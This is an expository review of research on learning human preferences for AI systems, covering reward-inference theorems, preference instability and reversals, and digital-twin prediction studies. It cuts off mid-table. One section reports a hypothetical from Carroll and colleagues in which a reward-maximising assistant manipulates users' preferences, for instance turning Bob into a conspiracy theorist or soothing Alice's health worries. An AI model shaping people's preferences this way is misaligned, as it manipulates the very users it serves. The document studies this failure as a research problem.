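The Boltzmann-rational model works well if the system only needs to find the best policy. It doesn't matter whether people choose the best action 51% or 99% of the time, or whether their mistakes follow the model's formula. But the best action must be their most common choice in every situation, which rules out regular lapses like the pantry owner's. Perfect rationality is the most fragile of the three assumptions, although it seems the natural simplification.

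None of the models is robust to mistakes about the dynamics or the discount factor. If the system assumes even odds for the door and the person is acting on slightly different odds, the inferred reward function can be wrong by 0.5 on the distance scale, which makes it nearly unrelated to the true one. A slightly wrong discount factor can cause an equally large error. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since engineers tend to choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily and often cannot tell afterwards which one produced a given behaviour.

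This is also a problem for inferring human preferences, because all three models assume a constant discount rate and people don't seem to have one. Many studies in psychology and economics suggest that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate prove their theorem for a constant rate that is slightly wrong and leave hyperbolic discounting to future work, but a larger mismatch seems unlikely to be safer.

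Small errors in the record of behaviour can matter too. If someone's rewards for two options differ by only 0.004, then under the Bradley–Terry formula she chooses the better one 50.1% of the time. A few hundred observations couldn't distinguish that from 49.9%, which would imply the opposite preference. The distance measure treats confusing the two as the largest possible error, even though it matters very little to someone with so weak a preference. Skalse and Abate prove that considering only reward functions above a certain size doesn't solve this, because a function can be large overall even when the part that affects choices is tiny.

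### How much weight to give the worst case

These theorems rule out certain guarantees, but they don't establish what usually happens. The most alarming examples require rewards in the thousands that cancel exactly, and few people feel that strongly about two rooms while being content to let chance choose between them.

Skalse and Abate respond to this objection by pointing out that transfer can fail even when the person's preferences aren't strange, because for *every* true reward function there is a misleading one that fits the same behaviour. This only partly answers the objection, since the misleading function may itself be strange, and a sensible learning algorithm might never propose it. They accept that if people's true rewards tend to be simple, and the algorithm prefers simple explanations, the inferred function could be close to the truth with high probability. This works only if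 no two simple functions fit the same behaviour but disagree in the new environment. The door example fails this condition, because the simplest explanation is that the person doesn't care about the rooms, but her behaviour would be the same if she did.

Engineers can also restrict what rewards depend on. For example, they can let a reward depend on where the person is and what she does, but not on where the action takes her. Two such reward functions can't differ only in how they spread the same average reward over an action's outcomes, so the theorem about changed dynamics does not apply. Similarly, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, rewards can't be shifted between earlier and later steps, so the theorem about discounting does not apply either.

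Both restrictions help only if they are true of the person. The restriction on outcomes rules out a reward for *entering* room 1 but still allows one for *being* there, which is enough to bring back the puzzle of the door. Skalse and Abate think such restrictions change little overall. They advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the learned rewards, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and choosing policies on the assumption that the rewards may be wrong. Making that assumption matters more the harder a system optimises the rewards it has learned.

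### Choosing what to observe

Anyone who can rebuild the corridor can easily solve the puzzle of the door by giving each room its own door and seeing which one she takes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) develops this idea into a method, and its results are much more encouraging.

Running more experiments can remove all but two kinds of ambiguity about a person's preferences. The first is the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them, which is harmless. The second is whether the person is indifferent to everything, because someone who is indifferent may act exactly like a person with strong preferences.

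The method assumes that the experimenter can set the dynamics at will and that each state has a fixed reward. If the states are rooms, for example, the experimenter first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the rooms and letting the person stay in one or switch to the other. The rooms she prefers go through to the next round, until only her favourite is left. A second tournament finds the room she likes least.

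The experimenter then measures every other room against the person's favourite and least favourite. The person can stay in her current room or take a gamble between those two. If she is indifferent when the gamble carries a 30% chance of the least favourite room, her current room is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each trial halves the range of possible values for a room, and the experimenter can test all the rooms at once. For 100 rooms and a precision of 1%, I estimate this takes about 21 environments, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. Because the resulting values are correct up to scale and a constant, they apply under any dynamics.

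Nobody has that much control over a real person's world, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm picks each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it can guarantee, however the agent responds. It needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

Researchers tested an algorithm for inferring rewards from behavior on simulated agents in mazes, where the experimenter could add and remove walls. An agent that always heads for one square may value only that square, or it may also value another on the way. Moving the walls can reveal, for example, that it prefers the second square when that is at most 4 steps away and the first is at least 11. In the main test, one square of a 10 × 10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single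 maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average. Observing the agent in a series of mazes reduced this ambiguity, and the algorithm was effective at recovering the rewards.

The maze results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern rewards learned in one environment. But they are hard to apply to people, because the agents in the mazes were perfectly rational, and more environments do not help when a person's rationality is unknown. Experimenters can vary the walls of a maze or the price of a flight, but they also cannot stage the situations that matter most, such as a child's illness.

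People do run some of these experiments on themselves when they try options they later give up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also worked out how fast an observer's estimate of a learner's preferences improves if the learner's own estimates improve steadily and she keeps choosing with some randomness. In a typical case, the observer's average error falls roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices would cut it to about a tenth. If her options depend on the situation, the observer learns mainly about situations she often enters and nothing about those she never enters.

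If the observer knows only that a person's average regret is shrinking, the observer can do almost as well as she does, by her own standards, by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice, because engineers may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

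### Predicting the action instead

Perhaps a system could predict what someone will do in a new setting without knowing their reward function. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an agent's behaviour in a familiar setting determines its behaviour in a new one. They had AI systems in mind. Most of their results make prediction easier by assuming that the observer knows the agent's utility, that the agent maximises it, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the familiar setting. The observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs about why its actions have those effects.

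An observer who has seen an AI's choices in one setting may be unable to predict its choices in another. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works for its usual patients. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. Two different causal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they favour different treatments under the new conditions.

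The observer can still partly infer what the AI believes. Utility in this example runs from 0 to 1, so before the observer sees any data, the AI might believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 1 worse to 1 better than treatment 0. The data narrow this range to between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better. Most of the range favours treatment 1, but the observer cannot rule out either choice. If the AI's beliefs match its familiar setting only approximately, the range widens to between 0.55 worse and 0.88 better.

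Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change like this. The observer is more likely to be able to do so when the new condition was already common in the familiar setting, and observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible actions further. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data there is. Giving the agent information about the new setting helps, though not always enough. When the AI in the example moves from young patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure, to older ones, 90% of whom do, the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

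People are harder to predict than these agents in at least one respect, because nobody can observe their utility directly. Bellot and colleagues consider agents that pursue something other than the utility an observer measures. Unless the observer assumes some connection between the two, an agent's past behaviour places no limits on what it will do in a new setting. So even predicting a person's actions directly requires assumptions about what they want.

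### Putting the purpose into words

If some assumptions are unavoidable, a language model may be a good source of them. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tests this idea with robot arms. Someone who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop probably wants to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. A robot that has only seen the cup and the laptop may instead learn to avoid laptops. That rule fits the demonstrations equally well, but it fails when the robot has to carry the coffee past a phone.

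One system uses a language model, GPT-4o, to compare what a person did with what a robot would have done by default, such as taking the shortest path. The model describes the difference as a general aim, such as "pack art supplies", so the user never has to state it. When the robot meets new objects, the model identifies which ones serve that aim. The system treats a relevant object as if it were the one in the demonstrations and the rest as distractions, then applies the original reward function without retraining it. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush will pack modelling clay but leave out a toothbrush, even though the word "toothbrush" is more similar to "paintbrush".

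Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. The system had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. It did 7% better than the best alternative on the two simpler tasks and 20% better on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking a language model without telling it the aim. On a physical robot, the system correctly favoured packing the clay and putting an iPhone away with the valuables. In the simulations, the researchers wrote a reward function to stand in for the person, so the results show that the method can apply a known aim to new objects but are weaker evidence that it can find the aims of real people.

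The theorems still apply to such a system. It does well because the language model's common sense rules out reward functions that fit the demonstrations but hardly anyone would have. Skalse and Abate discuss this kind of restriction, which works when the model's guess about the person is right. Sometimes common sense leaves more than one reasonable guess. A person who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies, in which case she also wants the clay, or painting supplies, in which case she doesn't. Amin and colleagues report that the language model may vary unpredictably in how broadly it describes an aim, and their system does not yet hold back when it is unsure. They suggest a future version could ask the user.

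## Preferences that waver, change or do not yet exist

Asking users what they prefer helps only if they have an answer to give. People sometimes answer the same question differently a few days later, or answer differently depending on how it is phrased. Sometimes they have no ranking of the options, or the system they are using changes their ranking. In all of these cases, prediction is hard partly because there may be no single, fixed preference.

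### The same question on another day

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how steady people's moral judgements are over up to two weeks. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as the years spent waiting, the number of dependent children and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. In one case from the paper's extended version (2025), the patients differ in only four ways. The first has no children, doesn't drink and has no criminal record, but is obese. The second has three children and a normal weight, but has a drink a day and two convictions for violent crimes.

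Participants completed up to five sessions, roughly two days apart. Each had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and the facts shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more divided between the patients. People who weighed many facts or deliberated for longer were also less consistent. Many people dropped out before the third session. If they were less careful than those who stayed, the public would depart from their usual answers more often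 than these figures suggest.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
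|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact they found most important |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more facts |
| Wavering | Steady | 55 | They went on weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Wavering | Shifting | 153 | They went on weighing many facts but changed how much each one counted |

Because of the median split, the sizes of the groups don't show how many people are steady. Neural networks that each learned from one person's answers and predicted that person's other answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, though it predicted every group less well than the individual networks did. In three of four tests, predictions for the last group also tended to get worse over time. The language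 model was GPT-2, from 2019, and each individual network learned from at most a few hundred answers. A current model might do much better, so the gaps between the groups are more informative than the error rates.

Someone might change an answer because she has thought about it and decided, for instance, that a criminal record shouldn't count against a patient. Keswani and colleagues call such changes legitimate and think an AI system should follow them. She might also change her answer because she is tired or distracted, and a system should ignore that change.

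The data don't show which of these happened. Participants in the two steady groups came to rely on fewer facts, perhaps because they were tired and saving effort. In that case, their early answers are the better guide. But people also simplify their reasoning as they work out what they think, and then the later answers are better. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, since a record of choices doesn't show which of them were mistakes. Some training methods give more weight to recent answers and others treat contradictions as errors and smooth them over, but each suits only one kind of change.

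Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but people's accounts of their reasons are not fully reliable either. Participants in the steady groups tended to report being influenced by more facts than their answers suggested.

### What wavering does to an accuracy score

Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time, and her lapses are random. If someone asks her twice, her answers match when both are usual (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are lapses (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Her *test-retest agreement*, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked again, is therefore 82%. More generally, if she gives her usual answer with probability q, the agreement is

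q² + (1 − q)²

If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time and lapses at random otherwise, no system can predict the lapses. The best it can do is predict her usual answer every time, which makes it right 90% of the time.

Some studies of digital twins (language models given extensive data about one person) divide a system's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement. This assumes that no system can predict her answer better than her own earlier answer does. But her earlier answer may have been a lapse, so it is a worse guide than her usual answer. If her two answers agree 82% of the time, a system that is right 82% of the time scores 100%, even though it makes almost twice as many errors as the best possible system. That system would be right about 90% of the time and score 110%.

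The problem gets worse the more people waver. The first and last rows below correspond to the two ends of the range that Keswani and colleagues found:

| Usual answer given | Test-retest agreement | Best possible accuracy | Best accuracy ÷ agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% of the time | 89% | 94% | 106% |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 80% of the time | 68% | 80% | 118% |

Average agreement isn't enough to correct for this, because people with the same average can differ in how predictable they are. Imagine two people who each agree with themselves 75% of the time. The first gives her usual answer to each question about 85% of the time, so a system could predict her with about 85% accuracy. The second always gives the same answer to half the questions and in effect tosses a coin on the rest, so no system could do better than 75%. To tell these people apart, researchers would have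 to ask each question several times and look at the questions separately.

The 90% limit applies only to unpredictable lapses. The pantry's owner eats chips at night and leaves them alone in the morning, so a system that takes the time of day into account can predict this apparent wavering. Memory also distorts the figures, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

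The limit also applies only to predicting single answers. A system predicting someone's *usual* answer could be right every time, and random lapses are easy to average out. If a person gives their usual answer 90% of the time, asking them three times and taking the majority answer recovers it about 97% of the time.

### Answers that depend on the question

Averaging a person's answers doesn't help if their usual answer depends on how the question is asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play.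 About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for.

Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. 83% of the students never did the opposite, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet.

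Careless mistakes can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what the answers would look like if students truly preferred the safer bet with probability p in both tasks but sometimes reported the opposite by accident. To fit the results, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never be more than 0.25. They propose instead that people setting a price, unlike people choosing between bets, start from the amount they could win and then lower it to allow for the odds, usually by too little. This inflates the price of the long shot.

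The pattern also appeared when 44 people, including seven who worked as dealers, gambled with their own money in a Las Vegas casino (Lichtenstein and Slovic, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). When choosing between attractive bets, players picked the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot.

Some people stand by both answers even after they see the conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences in a version of the experiment with real payments, and pressed them to change their minds. Six soon did, three gave in only when they saw how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused. In one transcript, a student has priced the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. Lichtenstein sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the safer bet, which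 he prefers, and buys that back for 401. He is now 149 points worse off, and she could repeat the trades. He sees the problem but still wants to play the safer bet, and feels that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational".

Such a student chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. As with the pantry owner's chips, the preference engineers infer depends on which data they use, and more data of either kind would only make them more confident in that inference.

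Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews more than two decades of research on such reversals, including a study by economists who tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it. He argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already have, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. In one study he describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

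An AI system that asks a person about an unfamiliar situation may therefore not uncover a preference she already had. Because the reversals follow a pattern, the system could learn to predict her answer to each version of the question quite accurately and still not know which answer to act on. Whoever words the question also helps to decide the answer. Slovic describes a similar argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that a doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so deliberately but without taking over.

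Experience can make preferences more consistent. Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people faced the same bets repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. In *Preference discovery* (2025), an online experiment with fictitious goods, participants learned most but not all of their tastes by trying things, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. However, the experimenters had assigned those tastes, so participants had definite preferences to discover. A person facing a new kind of decision may not have such preferences, and may face that decision only once.

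### Options that a person cannot rank

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. But a woman with two job offers, one near her ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad, might be unable to say which is better. Say the employer abroad then offers her another $500 a year. She would rather have that job with the extra $500 than without it, so if she had been indifferent between the two offers, she would now prefer the one abroad. But she probably still can't say which is better. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it suggests that some preferences are incomplete.

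No reward function can represent her position, because it must give the two jobs either equal or unequal rewards. Suppose she would choose the better-paid version of the job abroad over the original 95% of the time, which is a reward difference of about 3 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If she is evenly split between the original version and the job at home, they must have the same reward. The formula then predicts that she will choose the better-paid job abroad over the job at home 95% of the time, but she is still torn between them.

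Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values may share no common scale, and suggest representing preferences with several numbers instead of one. Each job could have separate scores for family, interest and pay. One job would rank above another only if none of its scores were lower and at least one was higher. The better-paid version of the job abroad would then rank above the original, and neither would rank above or below the job at home. A system built this way would make fewer predictions, but it wouldn't assign people rankings they don't have.

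She may have a preference that she hasn't worked out yet, and in some cases like hers that must be true. Her behaviour can't show whether she had one, because she eventually has to take one of the jobs and the record will show only which one she took. Surveys that force a choice have the same limitation. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to pick one of the two patients, so some of the wavering over hard cases may have come from people who ranked neither above the other.

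An assistant should treat indifference differently from an inability to rank options. Someone who is indifferent between two brands of milk will be happy for it to pick one, but someone who can't rank two jobs probably wants to decide herself.

### Preferences that the system changes

A system can also alter the preferences it is trying to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. It isn't clear which instruction the assistant should follow.

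If engineers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat fast food without guilt and be truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

Most models of AI systems assume that a person has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would come to like them. Showing him the first one has a reward of −100 by his original preferences. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100. If the system judges each step by what Bob wants at the time, the total reward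 is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Counting only his original preferences would prevent this, but it causes other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the engineers learn his preferences, the system will keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that counts only this ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one after he has come to hate it.

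They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a weakness in all of them:

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | Old preferences may become locked in |
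| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone to develop better ones |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do very little |
| The person's now, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable and may still mislead, as clickbait does |
| One version's, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
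| Every version's, so that none is worse off than without the system | Often the only option left is to do nothing |

We can't tell from the rewards alone which answer is right. Suppose the system had instead nudged Bob into joining a choir, which he dreaded at first and then loved. The rewards could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, but most of us would think the system had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues also argue that changing the story can change our intuitions even when the mathematics stays the same.

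These are simple invented examples, so they show that each answer can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming that everyone's preferences, and how they change, are already known. This makes their result more troubling, because even a system that could perfectly predict all of Alice's future preferences would still have to be told which of them to serve. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people mostly manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of how to help someone whose wishes change.

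### How many preferences are stable?

Many everyday preferences raise none of these problems. The pantry's owner wants milk every week and would say so whenever and however an app asked, so the system can order it. In the kidney study, even moral judgements about strangers were fairly steady when almost all the facts favoured one patient.

Wavering may also do little harm in many cases where it is common. If someone picks each of two soups half the time because she likes them equally, a system can serve either and she will hardly regret it. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets for average value, so a student who got the "wrong" bet would have lost very little on average.

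But this defence doesn't cover every case. The students in the first experiment were not indifferent between the bets. Most of them (65%) never described a preference as slight, and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. Options may also be hard to rank when a great deal depends on the choice, as when someone can't decide between two jobs, or between two patients who both need a kidney.

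Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks, and for contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A weekly food order fits that description, and a system could probably predict it well from a few months of receipts. But a person facing a first serious diagnosis, or a kind of plan that nobody has proposed before, may need help to work out what she wants before there is anything for a system to predict.

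## How well language models predict particular people

Researchers can test language models on a much wider range of preferences than the buying habits that receipts show, because a model can use almost anything a person has said about herself and can answer almost any question in words. They put the same new questions to a person and her digital twin, a model given information about her, and compare the answers. Most questions ask for a stated judgement, and some ask for a choice. None of the tests below measures what people would think after reflection.

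### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since retitled the paper and replaced the original language model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5.

Researchers had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

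The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as she would. They left out her answer to the question they were testing, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. These are the results for the remaining 150:

| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
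| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given her other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, given her interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given both | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts such as age, race and party made the model barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but the interview raised accuracy by ten percentage points. Most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, with accuracy falling only to 67.1%. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and the model could use them to infer answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

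The extra information also improved predictions of personality. On a five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with the interview and surveys. When participants answered a second time, their answers differed from their first by an average of 0.30.

Giving the model more than demographics did not help it predict choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data about each person. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is a significant limitation for anyone who wants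 a digital twin to act for a person, since the games were the part of the study in which money was at stake.

### What "85%" means

In the 2024 version of this study, the twins scored 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' test-retest agreement, though people often cite it as the accuracy itself. Twins with only demographic information scored about 70% on the same measure.

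With the latest figures, the ratio is 87% with the interview alone (69.4 ÷ 79.5) and 92% with the interview and surveys together. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% without using any information about the individual. The ratio's denominator, test-retest agreement, also isn't a true ceiling on accuracy.

A more informative measure is how much of the gap a twin closes between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. That gap is 20.2 points. Twins given only demographics close about 5% of it, those given the interview close half, and those given both the interview and surveys close two thirds. By this measure, the twins capture a good deal about individuals but fall well short of copying them.

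A second set of twins produced a similar main result. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on biases. Twins built from the answers were about 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the participants' own consistency.

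### Nineteen new studies

Most of the questions in both projects came from established surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, some using unpublished material. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one person's earlier answers.

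Peng and colleagues measured accuracy with a formula that gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A second measure, the correlation across people for each question, shows whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

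| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using five hundred of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person. The improvement over using demographics was 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose more, to 0.197, but that is still low. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

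Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With only demographic information, their twins might both give ratings of 3. With full information, the twins might give ratings of 3 and 5. These ratings put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

These results also show that a ratio like 88% can mean little. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the participants' own test-retest accuracy as 0.817, measured on other questions. Dividing accuracy by that figure gives 92% for the full twins, but also 90% for a model with no information about the person.

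To test whether the model or the information limited the twins' accuracy, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning method on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 earlier answers may not contain much information about these outcomes. The twins had about the same correlation as the conventional method did with 180 people's answers, without using any answers to the new question.

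### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five. These analyses were exploratory.

The twins showed too little individuality. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers differed by 0.252 of the scale from those of the person it simulated, but by only 0.175 from those of the same model given no personal information.

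*Stereotyping.* The twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those of versions that had only demographic information. Both comparisons make the twins look slightly worse than they are, because people are inconsistent too. A test-retest accuracy of 0.817 means that a person's answer differs from their own earlier answer by about 0.18 on average.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

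*Ideological bias.* The twins expressed more trust in other people and more favourable views of technology than their human counterparts did. For example, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

The twins were too rational in some ways. They tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong, and they failed to reproduce some familiar biases. They strongly tended to stick with a default option in a classic published experiment, but not in an unpublished one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the published result from its training data.

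An overly rational twin is not necessarily a better guide to what someone would want on reflection. The twin's extra knowledge and consistency come from the language model, and nothing in the study shows that it applies them to the person's own aims. The pantry owner's twin might turn down the chips because most food advice recommends it, even though on reflection she would want a small bag.

Park and colleagues tested for many of the same problems and found most of them smaller. Their twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, so they had moved away from the generic model. Accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. But excess rationality in the games did not shrink.

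### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams calculated correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024 because they compared each person's answers with her twin's across questions. Suppose almost everyone says that they love their family, quite like their job and hate parking fines. A model that gives those answers for everybody will correlate strongly with each person across the three questions, even though it cannot tell any two people apart. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people, which would be zero for this model.

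The studies also measured accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on most survey questions, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, which gives random answers a score of 0.629 and leaves a narrow range for useful differences. But scoring can't fully explain the different results, because personal information closed only about a sixth of the gap between the generic model and the participants' own consistency in Peng and colleagues' studies (0.014 out of 0.083), far less than the two thirds in the General Social Survey.

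Accuracy seems to depend most on how similar the questions are to the information the model was given about the person. The interviews covered family, work, religion and politics, and so does the General Social Survey. The survey twins were also given the person's answers to other questions from that survey. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys are good at predicting attitudes because this is "like predicting like". Peng and colleagues used personality tests and economic puzzles to predict responses about luxury goods, online privacy and fees on a bill, which are much less similar. Park and colleagues faced a similar gap when they used life stories to predict how people play games with money, and personal information didn't help them either.

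The two studies are therefore more consistent than their headline results suggest. A twin can predict a person quite well on subjects close to what she has already told it, but on more distant subjects it does little better than a generic guess. This is distribution shift again, though the language model's general knowledge partly compensates for it.

Two other facts affect how much confidence the results deserve. Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they collected the data before founding it. The team also hasn't released the interviews, for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot simply rebuild the twins. Peng and colleagues have published their data and code.

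### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model directly on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session in words, including the instructions, options and results, and trained the model to predict the responses.

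The main test used data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment, which had been held back from training. Each model's score was the average of −ln(probability), using the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

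Binz and colleagues then changed the experiments. Converted in the same way, the results were:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The task: three slot machines in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The domain: logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

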